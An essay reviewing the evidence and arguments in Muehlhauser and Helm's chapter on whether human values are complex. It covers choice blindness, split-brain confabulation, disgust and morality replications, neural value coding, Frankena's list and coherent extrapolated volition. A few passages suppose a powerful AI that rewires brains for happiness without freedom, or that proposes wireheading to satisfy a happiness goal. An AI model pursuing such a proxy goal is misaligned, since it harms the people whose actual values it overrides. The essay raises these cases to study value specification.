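
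### Swapped photographs

Muehlhauser and Helm think people infer their own desires much as they infer other people's, and often get them wrong, although most people assume they can look inward and see what they want. Their main example is *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, by Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005).

Johansson and colleagues showed 120 people (70 of them women) 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces. For each pair, participants pointed to the face they found more attractive. On some trials the experimenter then slid the chosen photograph across the table and asked why they had chosen it. For three of the pairs, he used a card trick to give them the other photograph instead. Some participants had two seconds to look at each pair, some had five, and some had as long as they liked.

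People noticed the switch at the time in only 46 of 354 trials, or 13%. Including switches that people later claimed to have noticed, the figure was no more than 26%. Participants with unlimited time noticed more switches, but it made no difference whether the two faces looked alike. When people justified a choice they had not made, they sounded as emotional, detailed and confident as when they justified a real one. Johansson and colleagues called the effect choice blindness.

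The 2012 chapter gets some details wrong. It says that the participants were men, and its example of an invented reason is "I like her smile", said by someone who had chosen a solemn-faced woman. In the closest example that Johansson and colleagues discuss, a participant had chosen a smiling woman and, while holding the picture of a solemn one, said that she had smiled. They count this as a truthful report because it describes the original choice. Their example of clear invention is a participant who chose a blonde woman and then gave her dark hair as the reason.

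According to *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, researchers have since found choice blindness in many other settings, including consumer preferences, moral decisions and people's reports of their own symptoms. People also underestimate the effect. *This is the person you selected* (2014) reports that when Johansson's team described the procedure to participants, the vast majority were confident they would have noticed a switch.

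It is less clear that people really fail to notice the switch. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, suspected that many participants notice and keep quiet. In their first experiment, 41 people chose the more beautiful of two photographs, and in 8 of 30 trials the computer then showed them the wrong one. Participants reported 56% of the switches as they happened. After the researchers explained the trick, participants correctly identified 84% of the switched pairs. They caught 92% either during the trials or afterward.

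Ten of the 41 participants did not mention any switch during the experiment, but later identified almost seven of their eight switches on average. Nine of these ten said they had assumed the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for choosing pictures they had not chosen. Participants' pupils also widened more at switched pictures than at others, even when they did not mention the switch.

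The two experiments differ in ways that could explain much of the gap. A convincing card trick gives people a strong reason to doubt their memory, while people know that a computer can make mistakes. Eight switches also give people more chances to become suspicious than three do. At the first switch, only 24% of Grassi's participants spoke up, which is much closer to the 2005 result. People who identify a switched pair afterwards may not have noticed it at the time, since once they know about the trick, they could work it out from which picture they preferred. The pupil measurements are better evidence of noticing, although only 16 usable trials came from switches that participants never reported.

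Other experiments suggest that silence is not the whole explanation. *Choice blindness persists despite explicit instructions to detect false feedbacks* describes an online study in which people still accepted choices they had not made, even though the researchers had told them to look out for false ones. Social judgment matters too. Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues report in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* that signs of an incompetent experimenter affect the result. Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *The right face at the wrong place*, found the reverse effect, in which people confidently rejected an outcome they wanted if they had reached it through the wrong action. Their later preferences changed as a result.

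Either explanation is a problem for a machine that learns values by asking people, because they may not know why they chose something, or may know and say something else to avoid a fuss. But the preferences in these experiments were mostly weak, between strangers' faces or photographs that people had seen for a few seconds, so the results are little evidence about whether a woman knows that she loves her sister.

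### Invented reasons after brain surgery

Surgeons have sometimes treated severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the bundle of nerve fibres joining the two halves of the brain. Each half receives what appears on the opposite side of the field of view, and in most people only the left half can speak. An experimenter can therefore show an instruction to the right half of a patient's brain and ask the left half to explain what happens next.

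In the case Muehlhauser and Helm cite, the instruction was "walk", and the patient left his chair. When the experimenter asked why, he said he wanted a drink from the fridge. The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga, who studied such patients for decades, called the system that makes up these explanations the "interpreter".

In an experiment from the 1970s, Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a chicken claw to a patient's left hemisphere and a snowy scene to his right. From a set of pictures, his right hand chose a chicken and his left hand chose a shovel, which went with the snow. When asked about the shovel, he said that people need one to clean out the chicken shed.

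His speaking hemisphere had not seen the snow, so it could not give the right answer. The experiment shows that a person can fluently invent a reason and believe it, but not how often people with intact brains do so, and the evidence comes from a few patients. In 2017 Yair Pinto and colleagues found that two split-brain patients could report the presence and position of shapes anywhere in their field of view, whether they answered in words or with either hand. This casts doubt on how completely the surgery divides perception, though the study did not test invented explanations.

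### Bad smells and clean hands

Muehlhauser and Helm argue that people know the causes of their moral judgments no better than the causes of their everyday choices. They say that rule-based moral thinking, which Kant considered a matter of reason, is largely emotional and may mostly consist of justifying a reaction a person has already had. They also say that people's moral judgments change significantly when there is freshly baked bread nearby, when a room has been sprayed with fart spray at a level too low to notice consciously, and when people feel clean.

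The study they cite on pleasant smells, by Robert Baron and Jill Thomley, concerns task performance and helping others, not moral judgment. The fart spray comes from *Disgust as embodied moral judgment* (2008), by Simone Schnall and colleagues, and it was strong enough to notice. Participants judged several actions while standing beside a bin that was clean, mildly smelly or stinking, depending on their group. One action was releasing a documentary over the objections of immigrants who had not realized they were being interviewed on film. Both groups with a smelly bin judged the actions more harshly than the group with the clean bin.

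In three further experiments, Schnall's team put people in a disgusting room, asked them to recall a disgusting experience, or showed them a film clip. Disgust again led to harsher judgments, but *Moral judgment as information processing*, a review of the field, adds that this held only for people who were very conscious of their bodily sensations. In another experiment, only conservatives judged more harshly after a bitter drink. Chance becomes a more plausible explanation when an effect keeps appearing in only one part of the sample and that part differs from study to study.

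Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, combined 50 results from published and unpublished experiments in which disgust had nothing to do with the act that people were judging. The average effect was d = 0.11, which means the typical disgusted person judged more harshly than about 54% of the people who were not disgusted. When Landy and Goodwin corrected for journals' preference for positive results, the effect was −0.01. They also thought that flaws common in these experiments made even 0.11 an upper limit. In 2020, 11 laboratories repeated the bitter-drink experiment with more than 1,100 people and found no effect.

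More recent studies have not settled the matter. Salvo, Ottaviani and Mancini (2025), in *Bidirectional interplay of disgust and morality*, combined results on whether immoral acts make people feel disgust and whether disgust makes people judge acts more harshly, two questions that researchers often confuse. For the first, they found a moderate effect of 0.55 across 78 results, on a scale much like Landy and Goodwin's. They also found support for the second, and only that effect would mean that an irrelevant smell can change a moral judgment. But combined estimates in psychology are often larger than the effects found when many laboratories repeat an experiment together, which is a reason for caution about a positive result here.

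Donner, Azaad and colleagues (2023), in *Specificity Versus Generality*, found that people who are easily disgusted tend to condemn more. The correlation was 0.23 in data from 72,443 people, which accounts for about 5% of the differences in how much people condemn. Because the finding concerns a lasting trait, it doesn't show how much a bad smell affects anyone's judgment.

If disgust does matter, researchers disagree about which judgments it affects. One theory links disgust to purity, so a bad smell should mainly make people condemn acts such as drinking urine. Olatunji, Puncochar and Cox (2016), in *Effects of Experienced Disgust on Morally-Relevant Judgments*, had people put a hand in imitation vomit, ice water or room-temperature water. In their first study, the ice water led to the harshest judgments, which suggests that any kind of discomfort might make people judge more harshly. In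 their second, people with a hand in the imitation vomit recommended harsher punishment for purity violations than for other violations.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scents of right and wrong*, found nearly the opposite. They had 36 students in Guangzhou judge the same six acts in three sessions, two weeks apart, with a bottle of strawberry scent, fishy scent or plain water in front of them. The fishy smell made them condemn harm, such as stepping on a kitten's tail, more than the strawberry smell did, but had no effect on their judgments of purity. Among 93 children aged three to six, the smells affected the judgments of only the four- and five-year-olds. Small studies of a weak or absent effect would probably produce scattered results like these.

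The research on cleanliness is no firmer. The 2012 chapter cites a 2010 experiment by Chen-Bo Zhong and colleagues in which people who had cleaned their hands judged moral issues more harshly. In 2008, Schnall and two colleagues had reported that cleanliness made judgments milder. When David Johnson, Felix Cheung and Brent Donnellan repeated the 2008 experiments in 2014 with several times as many people, they found no effect.

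This removes most of the support for the claim that irrelevant surroundings significantly change people's moral judgments, and it weakens the larger claim that moral rules are mostly emotion with reasons added later. Landy and Goodwin conclude that their results are evidence against strong claims about emotion as a cause of moral judgment. People may still not know why they hold a moral view, but the smell experiments are poor evidence of that.

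### How a brain might compare options

In 1953 the economist Milton Friedman argued that people act only "as if" they were maximizing utility, and economists generally agreed that nobody was doing the sums. So it was a surprise, Muehlhauser and Helm say, when neuroscientists found neurons in primates whose firing rates encode how much an animal expects to gain from each action. They rely here on Paul Glimcher's 2010 book *Foundations of Neuroeconomic Analysis*. On this account, a choice between an orange and an apple goes roughly as follows:

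1. The brain settles on a set of options, here the orange and the apple.
2. For each option, some neurons fire at a rate that rises with its expected value, which depends on how much the person wants it and how likely she is to get it.
3. The rates fluctuate, so the same orange produces slightly different firing each time.
4. A further mechanism selects the option with the highest rate at the moment of choice or, in some situations, the first one whose rate reaches a threshold.

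Suppose the neurons for the orange fire 30 times a second on average and those for the apple 26 times, and that each rate varies independently with a standard deviation of 4. The difference between the rates averages 4, with a standard deviation of about 5.7. The orange therefore has the higher rate about 76% of the time, and the person takes the apple the rest of the time, although her values have not changed. Economists call models in which choices vary like this "random utility" models.

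Much of the evidence comes from monkeys choosing between juices. Suppose a monkey prefers one drop of grape juice to two drops of apple juice, prefers four drops of apple to one of grape, and is undecided at three. To that monkey, a drop of grape is worth three drops of apple. In 2006 Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad recorded from single neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes, while monkeys made such choices. Some neurons fired according to the value of one of the juices on offer, others according to which juice the monkey chose, and others according to the value of whatever it chose. A neuron in the last group would respond about equally to one drop of grape and three drops of apple, as might be expected if brains compare different goods on a single scale.

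Muehlhauser and Helm hoped such a scale would also help combine the preferences of many people. Kenneth Arrow had proved that no method of combining people's rankings can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. His result is a much smaller obstacle if the method can also use how strongly each person prefers one thing to another, and they took neuroscience to show that brains record the strength of preferences.

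Firing rates in different people's brains have no common scale. If Anna's neurons fire 30 times a second at the thought of a holiday and Ben's fire 20 times a second at the thought of a concert, it does not follow that Anna's wish is stronger. Even within one monkey, the rate is not a fixed measure of value. Padoa-Schioppa reported in 2009 that value neurons adjust to the range of rewards on offer, so the same drop of juice can produce a strong response when all the rewards are small and a weaker one when some are large.

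Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv went further in 2021 and argued that brains may not represent economic value by default. A neuron that fires more for a better juice might be tracking something that usually goes along with value, such as how much attention the monkey is paying. An animal could also learn directly what to do in each situation, or compare options by rules of thumb, without giving any option a number. For example, a person who always orders the second-cheapest wine chooses consistently, but her brain doesn't need to record what each wine is worth to her. Hayden and Niv accept that firing rates vary with estimated value, but dispute that the neurons' function is to produce such a value and that the brain needs it to choose.

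In the chapter, Muehlhauser and Helm acknowledge that neuroscientists still had much to learn, including how the brain combines value with probability, how it decides which options to consider, and when it decides to stop and choose. But they thought the existing findings suggested that the values the brain assigns are complex. The brain may work out the value of a thing by adding up the values of its many properties. It usually measures value relative to a reference point that changes, for example with what a person is looking at or thinks she owns. At least two different processes produce the values.

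### Habit and planning

Those two processes are model-free and model-based valuation. A model-free process makes an action more likely if a reward followed it last time, without representing why. A model-based process predicts what an action will lead to and evaluates that outcome. A driver who turns left out of her street from habit is using model-free valuation. If she works out which road leads to her sister's house, she is using model-based valuation.

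The standard experiment for telling them apart is the two-step task, which Nathaniel Daw and colleagues published in 2011. Seventeen people played 201 rounds of a game. They first chose between two symbols. One symbol usually led to a pink screen and the other to a blue one, but each led to the opposite screen 30% of the time. On the second screen they chose again for a chance to win money, and the odds drifted slowly during the game.

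Rounds in which a symbol leads to its less likely screen distinguish the two kinds of player. Suppose a player chooses the left symbol, which usually leads to the pink screen, but lands on the blue screen and wins money. A model-free player chooses left again because that choice was followed by a win, while a model-based player switches to the right symbol because it usually leads to the blue screen, where the money was.

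People behaved like a mixture of the two. A typical player's choices fitted a model that gave about 40% of the weight to planning. Daw and colleagues also scanned the players' ventral striatum, a brain region that responds when a reward is better or worse than expected. They had expected its signals to be model-free, but the signals reflected both processes, in about the same proportions as the person's choices. They concluded that this counted against a separate model-free learner.

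Later work also raised doubts about the mixture. In 2015 Thomas Akam, Rui Costa and Peter Dayan showed that a player with elaborate enough habits, such as "after a win on blue, choose right", can look like a planner. In 2020 Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare showed that a pure planner who misunderstands the game can look like a mixture, and that many participants did misunderstand it. When participants got more detailed instructions, their choices became mostly model-based, with little or no sign of simple model-free learning. Feher da Silva and Hare argued that a simple division into two processes cannot explain how people play.

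### The hidden utility function

Muehlhauser and Helm saw a practical use for this division, which Muehlhauser had suggested on LessWrong in January 2012 in "The Human's Hidden Utility Function (Maybe)". People's choices are inconsistent, so economists cannot fit a single utility function to them, but the inconsistency might come from several valuation systems competing for control. If the model-based system is consistent and is the one people would endorse on reflection, each person may have something like a utility function that the other systems obscure. Researchers could try to read it directly from the model-based system.

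Suppose a woman sets off on a Saturday to see her sister. At the end of her street, she can turn left for her office or right for her sister's house. The table gives the value of each turn under planning, under habit, and under two ways of mixing them.

| | Left, to the office | Right, to her sister |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 0 | 10 |
| Habit | 8 | 1 |
| 40% planning, 60% habit | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Half and half | 4.0 | 5.5 |

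A woman who wants to visit her sister might drive to the office out of habit. In this example, she goes to the office if planning has 40% of the influence on her choice, and to her sister's if it has half. A machine that observed only the drive to the office would conclude that she preferred to be at work. Earlier algorithms for learning preferences from inconsistent choices treated such mistakes as random deviations from a true utility function. Muehlhauser and Helm suggest using neuroscience to predict when habit overrules planning, and correcting for it. They present this as only a preliminary step, and say that a hidden utility function "may" exist.

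The two-step task does not show that planning has better values than habit, though that idea is appealing for slips like the wrong turn. Both processes in the task pursue money and differ only in how they work out which symbol leads to it. A planner multiplies the probability of each outcome by its value, so it needs a source for those values. If what the woman wants from a day with her sister is hard to describe, it is just as hard to describe inside the model-based system.

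Habit also poorly explains some of the inconsistencies the proposal is meant to remove. When people change their answer because an experimenter describes 200 survivors as 400 deaths, they have usually never faced the problem before and have no past reward to repeat. They seem to be deliberating badly. The chapter makes the proposal conditional on the model-based system being consistent, which nobody had shown.

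People would not always side with planning, either. Someone who visits a sick friend every week out of habit might calculate, one rainy evening, that the friend would not mind if she stayed at home. If she went anyway out of habit, she could well be glad afterwards. Choosing the model-based system as a person's true self is a judgment about which of her motives should count, and brain scans cannot settle that question.

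The later research makes the proposal harder to carry out. If planning and habit share the same brain signals, as Daw's scans suggested, researchers cannot record one and ignore the other. If Feher da Silva and Hare are right, many apparent habits are plans based on a mistaken idea of the situation. The machine would then have to separate what a person believes from what she wants, which is again the problem of deducing an irrational agent's preferences from its behavior. If Hayden and Niv are right, the brain may not store values for the machine to read.

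### Three different kinds of difficulty

Muehlhauser and Helm reason that because people lack direct access to their motivations, the motivations are difficult to specify. They also reason that because the brain computes value in complicated ways, human values are complex. A claim about complexity in Yudkowsky's sense is about something else, the length of the shortest exact description of what people value. All three can come apart:

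| | What is hard | A case without the other difficulties |
|---|---|---|
| Poor introspection | Saying what one wants | A man believes he wants justice but only ever wants to be admired |
| Messy encoding | Finding the value in the brain | A creature wants only sugar, but millions of noisy neurons drive it to find sugar |
| Long description | Writing the value out | A collector knows exactly which 5,000 unrelated stamps she wants |

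The man's wish can be stated in one line, though he would state it incorrectly. The collector can easily dictate her list, but it is long. The creature's goal is as short as the man's wish, though a neuroscientist might need years to discover it. Similarly, a pocket calculator needs many transistors to add two numbers, but the rule for addition is short.

Complicated machinery does not have to produce complicated values, and this applies to each of the chapter's findings about the brain. Someone who cares only about money and feels losses more than gains could have a changing reference point. Two learning processes could both serve the same simple goal, as they did in the two-step task. The chapter also counts the "pleasure gloss" as a sign of complexity, but if the brain adds the same gloss to the taste of sugar and to other pleasant sensations, the gloss is at least as much a sign of something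 they have in common. Any complexity would lie in the list of things that receive it.

Evidence that the brain values options on a single scale would not show that people want only one thing. A supermarket prices 20,000 products in dollars, so a shopper can compare any two, but the price list still has 20,000 entries. A common scale makes things easy to compare, but it does not show how many things are on it or whether a short rule could generate the prices. The complexity claim therefore does not depend on whether Padoa-Schioppa or Hayden and Niv are right about value neurons, though the hope of reading a utility function from the brain does.

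The smell experiments would not have helped much even if they had replicated. If a foul smell made people condemn a lie more harshly, an exact table of their judgments would need extra entries for smells, and few people would want a machine to act on those entries. *Requisite Variety in Ethical Utility Functions for AI Value Alignment* (2019) has a similar problem. It argues that an AI's utility function must model human ethical intuitions and reflect their variety, and that neuroscience and psychology are the best guides to that variety. But some of the variety is noise, and an accurate scientific description of it does not determine which part people would want to keep.

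The choice-blindness experiments still suggest that a programmer cannot rely on asking herself what she wants, or on asking other people and believing their answers, whether or not some participants noticed the switch and said nothing. A machine that learns values from what people say would therefore need to allow for wrong or polite answers.

To estimate how long a description of human values must be, researchers could ask how many factors a model needs to predict people's choices across many parts of life, and how fast its predictions improve as factors are added. Values would look compressible if a few factors were enough, while Yudkowsky's claim would gain support if the list kept growing. The main choice experiments could not test this because each used a single kind of good (faces, juice or money).

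## Lists of many goods, and whether reflection would shorten them

The standard illustration of complex value became a list by the American moral philosopher William Frankena. *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* cites his textbook *Ethics* (1973), and Yudkowsky used the list there to argue that even a long list may leave something out. The list has since been used more directly, as a sign that human values have no short description. That inference is harder to justify than it looks, because a long list can be easy to state, and because people might remove items if they thought harder about their values.

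### Frankena's list

The list has eighteen entries. The grouping in this table is not Frankena's.

| Theme | Entries |
|---|---|
| Being alive and well | Life, consciousness and activity; health and strength |
| Feeling good | Pleasures and satisfactions, of all or certain kinds; happiness and contentment |
| Knowing | Truth; knowledge, understanding and wisdom |
| Beauty | Beauty and harmony in things people contemplate; aesthetic experience |
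| Character and other people | Virtues; love, friendship and cooperation; a just distribution of goods and evils; reputation and esteem |
| The shape of a life | Harmony in one's own life; power and achievement; self-expression; freedom; peace and security; adventure and novelty |

Frankena explained in *Ethics* why a moral philosopher needs to know what is good in this sense. One of his two basic moral principles was beneficence, or doing good, and nobody can follow it without some idea of what makes a life go well. He separated things that are good in themselves from things that are good as means, such as going to the dentist. He doubted that even a painting could have value unless the experiences it makes possible are enjoyable or good in themselves. His readers could already recognize friendship and beauty, so he did not need to define either word precisely enough for a machine.

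According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value*, almost any philosopher who has asked what is good in itself will find their answer somewhere on the list. The most conspicuous omission is nature, since some people value wilderness or animal species for their own sake. So a very careful list left something out, as Yudkowsky feared.

The list's broad coverage also makes it weaker evidence than it seems. Five philosophers who each think that only one thing is good, a different thing in each case, would together produce a list of five goods. The list supports the complexity claim only if individual people want most of what is on it for its own sake. Most readers probably find that they do, but they learn this by checking themselves against the list, not from its length.

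### One good or many

Pluralists are philosophers who think several different things are good in themselves. Monists think only one thing is, and that everything else is good because it leads to it. The best-known monists are hedonists, who think only pleasure is good in itself and only pain is bad in itself. Epicurus held this view in ancient Greece, and Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick later defended it.

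A hedonist can argue by repeatedly asking why something is good. Helping a person in need is good because it is good for people to have what they need, and that is good because it brings them pleasure. If someone then asks what is good about pleasure, most people have no further answer, which suggests that the explanation ends there. Hedonists can also explain why people sometimes condemn pleasure. In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates argues that the pleasures of food, drink and sex seem bad only because they lead to pain and deprive people of other pleasures later.

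The English philosopher G. E. Moore found hedonism absurd because a hedonist has to prefer a world that contains only pleasure to one that has slightly less pleasure but also has knowledge, love, moral qualities and the enjoyment of beauty.

Yudkowsky makes a similar argument on the LessWrong Wiki, in a text last edited in 2016. A little more freedom often makes a person a little happier, so a weak machine whose only goal was happiness might promote freedom. A powerful one would look for better methods, like the machine in his 2011 paper that rewires brains to be happy without freedom. If people wanted freedom only as a means to happiness, they should not mind when a machine finds a more efficient means, but most people do.

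The hedonist's best reply is that these reactions are unreliable. People have only known love and knowledge in a world where both tend to bring pleasure, so they may be unable to imagine either without it. Their reactions also come partly from natural selection, which would have attached people to friends and status whether or not those things are good in themselves. Yudkowsky's evolutionary explanation of why people have so many drives can therefore also be a reason to distrust some of them. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, examine what arguments of this type mean for giving AI systems the right values.

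The pluralist can answer that natural selection also shaped what people enjoy, so the argument counts against pleasure too. The feeling that pleasure needs no further justification is itself an intuition, and a hedonist who dismisses intuitions must dismiss that one too. Besides, complexity of value is a claim about what people value. Even if people are wrong to care about freedom for its own sake, a machine that ignored freedom would still be ignoring something they care about.

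### Short lists and long definitions

Neither side of this debate settles how long a description of human values has to be. The number of things someone values and the length of the description can vary separately:

| | Short description | Long description |
|---|---|---|
| One good | The number of gold atoms | Beauty |
| Many goods | Every species of beetle | Frankena's list with every word defined |

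A conservationist who values each of the roughly 400,000 known beetle species for its own sake has a far longer list of goods than Frankena's, but she can state it in four words. Frankena's list takes only about 600 characters, or 600 bytes, and becomes long only when its terms are defined.

A programmer who defined beauty as symmetry would have to call a blank wall beautiful and a craggy mountain not. If she used people's ratings instead, she would have to decide whose ratings count, and whether they count when people are tired or following a fashion. Several of Frankena's entries are even harder to define because they contain the ideas the programmer is trying to explain. A machine can't use "morally good dispositions" or "just distribution" unless it already knows what is good and just. "Pleasures of all or certain kinds" leaves the reader to decide which kinds.

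Yudkowsky imagines a programmer who tries to explain "worthwhile happiness" to an AI. The AI first proposes filling the universe with tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. After more explanation and many labeled examples, it suggests a human brain with a wire in its pleasure center, and then a person in a perfect simulation. The programmer says that friendships should be real, and the AI asks what makes a friendship good. Each of the programmer's answers adds something that the earlier ones did not imply.

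Yudkowsky thinks that writing the full definition of happiness by hand would be at least as hard as writing a formal rule that recognizes pictures of cats, which he considers impossible. Programs can now recognize cats by learning from examples, and they typically need millions of numbers to store what they have learned. The comparison therefore suggests that a description of happiness would be long, but also that a machine could learn one without anybody writing it. The comparison is not a proof, and Yudkowsky admits that a definite proof would need an agreed account of what makes something valuable, such as reflective equilibrium.

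The philosopher Steve Petersen, following Nick Bostrom, notes in *Machines learning values* (2020) that philosophers cannot agree on how to define happiness in other equally abstract words, let alone in operations a computer can perform.

Monists face the same difficulty with their single good. A utilitarian who wants to maximize pleasure has to say whether a computer feels ten times as much pleasure when it stores a number ten times as large. She also has to say whether two identical minds count twice, whether to maximize the total or the average, and how to compare worlds with infinitely many people.

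### Starting from the values people have

Since nobody had a satisfactory list, the 2011 paper and the 2012 chapter proposed to start from the values people actually have and refine them. Muehlhauser and Helm introduce this idea with second-order desires, or desires about one's own desires. Mary wants cake but wishes she did not. Anthony, a sociopath, reads about altruism and wishes he wanted to help people. Ryan lost his sexual desire for his wife after a brain injury and wishes he still had it.

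Reflective equilibrium is one account of how such refinement might go. Suppose a woman believes that people should always keep their promises. She then judges that a man was right to miss a lunch to help the victim of a car crash, so she changes her principle to allow exceptions when someone's life is in danger. Because of the new principle, she reconsiders her decision to blame a colleague who once missed a meeting to take a stranger to hospital. She continues until her principles and her judgments about cases agree. Rawls meant the method for people thinking about justice. In Muehlhauser and Helm's version, people adjust their desires in light of their policies about which desires to have, and adjust those policies in light of their desires.

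Ideal preference theories, also known as full-information theories, define what is good for someone by what they would want under better conditions. Muehlhauser and Helm cite several without explaining how they differ:

- Richard Brandt (1979) asked which desires would survive if a person repeatedly and vividly thought about all the relevant facts. A man who wants a career only because he wrongly believes that it would please his parents might lose the desire.
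- Peter Railton (1986) asked what a fully informed version of a person would want the actual person to want. A dehydrated traveler may crave milk, while his informed self, who knows that milk would make things worse, would want him to want water.
- David Lewis (1989) said, roughly, that something is a value if people would want to want it once they had imagined it as fully as possible.

Railton's formulation is useful because an informed person may need different things from an uninformed one. Someone who already knows how every novel ends has no reason to read one, but she can still recommend a novel to her less informed self.

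Moore had already considered defining a good thing as one that people desire to desire. He objected that someone can always sensibly ask whether a thing with that feature is good, so "good" must mean something else. Philosophers disagree about whether his argument works. The argument is less of a problem for a machine's designers, who could use Lewis's idea to find out what is good without claiming that it defines the word.

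### Sobel's objections

Full-information theories assume that a person could know enough to compare every life open to her. In 1994 the philosopher David Sobel argued that this may be impossible. Reading a description of a life may not tell her what it would be like for her, so she would need to experience it. But some lives depend on not having experienced others. A woman who has lived as a touring singer, for example, cannot then experience life in a remote village as someone who knows nothing of the outside world.

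A person sampling possible lives could forget each one before starting the next and recover all her memories at the end. But nobody knows whether one mind could take in so many lives at once, or whether her judgment would then be worth trusting. Sobel also worried that an informed self might see the ordinary person's limited life much as people see life after severe brain damage. It might even conclude that the ordinary person would be better off dead, which would be bad advice for her.

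A machine could try to predict what the informed woman would say without putting anyone through these lives, but there may be no single answer to predict. Ten lives can be tried in more than 3.6 million orders, and if her verdict depends on the order, a defender of the theory needs a reason to prefer one of them. Muehlhauser and Helm cite Sobel's article alongside the theories it criticizes but do not discuss his objections.

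### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which Tarleton had presented to machine ethicists in 2010, applies the same approach to all of humanity. In Yudkowsky's 2004 essay, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky distinguishes Fred's decision, to take box A, from his volition, which is what he would have chosen if he had known the truth. Extrapolating a volition means working out what someone would want if they knew more, thought faster, had grown up further together with other people, and were more the person they wish they were.

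That last condition can overrule a decision even when the facts are clear. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says he wants to protect others, but is really acting out of hatred. Fred believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes one day to hate nobody. Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition because a Fred with less hatred would be horrified by it.

Extrapolation can also go wrong, and Yudkowsky proposes three measures of how far to trust it, which he describes as provisional:

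- Spread is how unpredictable the result is, for instance if someone has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow.
- Muddle is how much the person contradicts himself, for instance if he would reject a banana when he had one and complain when he did not.
- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is now.

An AI following CEV would act only where many people's volitions agree, but a strong and clear preference among 10% of people could outweigh a weak and muddled one among 60%. It would need much less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's distant future selves would greatly value cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive can understand. Yudkowsky thinks this would probably justify stopping people from destroying the world's cheesecakes, but might not justify making everybody eat more of them.

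This rule partly answers Sobel's worry about an informed self that has become a stranger, since such a self could give warnings but seldom instructions. It does not settle the order in which the self should have its experiences, though disagreement between the results of different orders would show up as spread. Yudkowsky says that if people's volitions are too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should fail visibly and safely, for example by shutting itself down.

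Yudkowsky gives no procedure for extrapolating. He calls the process "the dynamic" and says only that it does something complicated. He also warns that the name guarantees nothing, since someone could use it for a process that imagines Fred as a potted plant and reads his wishes from the waving of the leaves.

Another difficulty is how a machine could learn its final goals at all. Petersen points out that learning means correcting something against a standard, so if a machine corrects its goal this way, the standard is its real final goal. He discusses Bostrom's example of a machine told to realize whatever values are described in a sealed envelope. The machine can change its beliefs about what is in the envelope while its instruction stays the same. CEV works in a similar way. Its instruction might be fairly short even if the values it leads to would take a very long description, because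 most of the information is in the people it refers to.

### Muehlhauser and Helm's case for extrapolation

Muehlhauser and Helm claim six advantages for extrapolating people's values.

| Claimed advantage | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| The machine can use what people would want after reflection instead of what they happen to want now. | Reflection has to lead each person to a definite result. |
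| Moral progress can continue after the machine starts. | The procedure has to tell progress from mere change. |
| Reflection may remove the contradictions in a person's preferences. | There has to be a reason to give up one preference and keep the other. |
| Reflection may simplify people's values. A person who could choose her own preferences might stop demanding ice cream. | People have to prefer fewer desires. |
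| Simpler and more consistent values would be more suitable as a machine's goal. | The machine still has to learn people's complicated present values first. |
| Different people's values may converge. If one person wants to worship Jesus and another Allah, and both learn that neither exists, their desires may move closer together. | The disagreement has to rest on a factual mistake. |

The example about worship assumes an answer that billions of people would reject, and even if that answer were right, people's values might not converge much. One former believer might miss the community and another the certainty, and they could then want quite different things. Two people who agree on every fact can also disagree about how much freedom is worth giving up for safety.

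The chapter's examples give little support to the hope that reflection would simplify people's values. On reflection, Mary would drop a desire, but Anthony would gain one and Ryan would recover one he had lost. Reflection can also introduce distinctions, as it did for the woman who added an exception to her simple rule about promises.

Muehlhauser and Helm say they do not know which extrapolation procedure to use, whose values to extrapolate, how much values would converge, or whether a computer could run the procedure without causing unacceptable harm. They single out Yudkowsky's phrase about people having "grown up farther together" as especially vulnerable. They also ask how sure anyone could be that a machine would keep the extrapolated values while improving itself, and how to get a coherent starting point from the brain. For the starting point, they suggest the hidden utility function.

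They also ask how well people's values would withstand imperfect extrapolation. If missing one value can ruin the future, a procedure that wrongly discards one is as dangerous as a list that omits it. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* describes the view that only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best possible one. On that view, many futures that seem wonderful would be worse, even if guaranteed, than a 60–40 gamble between a near-perfect future and extinction. Forethought's researchers do not find this intuitively obvious, and anyone who rejects it has less reason to fear a slightly faulty extrapolation.

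### Wei Dai's question

Muehlhauser and Helm spend most of their chapter arguing that human values are complex, and end by hoping that extrapolated values, the ones people would have after reflection, will be simpler. This hope is consistent with their argument because their evidence concerns the values people have now. But they want the machine to pursue the extrapolated values, so if those turned out to be simple, a good goal could be short after all.

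Wei Dai had raised this problem on LessWrong in 2011, in *What's wrong with simplicity of value?* He accepted that evolution left people with many drives, but pointed out that some might be mere behavior that people would discard after enough thought. If someone's real values are the ones she would endorse in reflective equilibrium, the evolutionary argument does not show that they are complex. Dai did not claim that they are simple, and he also had doubts about reflective equilibrium.

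One commenter asked whether Dai would really give up boredom, sympathy for other people, or the wish not to be shaped too strongly by an outside agent. Dai thought he might. When he asked himself why he disliked a future without boredom, he found an aversion to things that look too easy. He suspected this came from wanting to seem like a person who enjoys challenges, which did not look like a good basis for his values. He also thought people need a reason to turn an intuition into a value, not just a reason to keep it.

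Others thought complexity would survive reflection. One argued that many values are self-preserving, because someone who wants to protect her family also wants to go on wanting it. An objector answered that many beliefs are self-preserving too, and that this is little reason to keep them. In a later reply, a reader suggested that reflection might simplify what people approve of but never what they like, and that a good life needs both. For example, someone who concluded that only knowledge matters might still enjoy reading funny websites.

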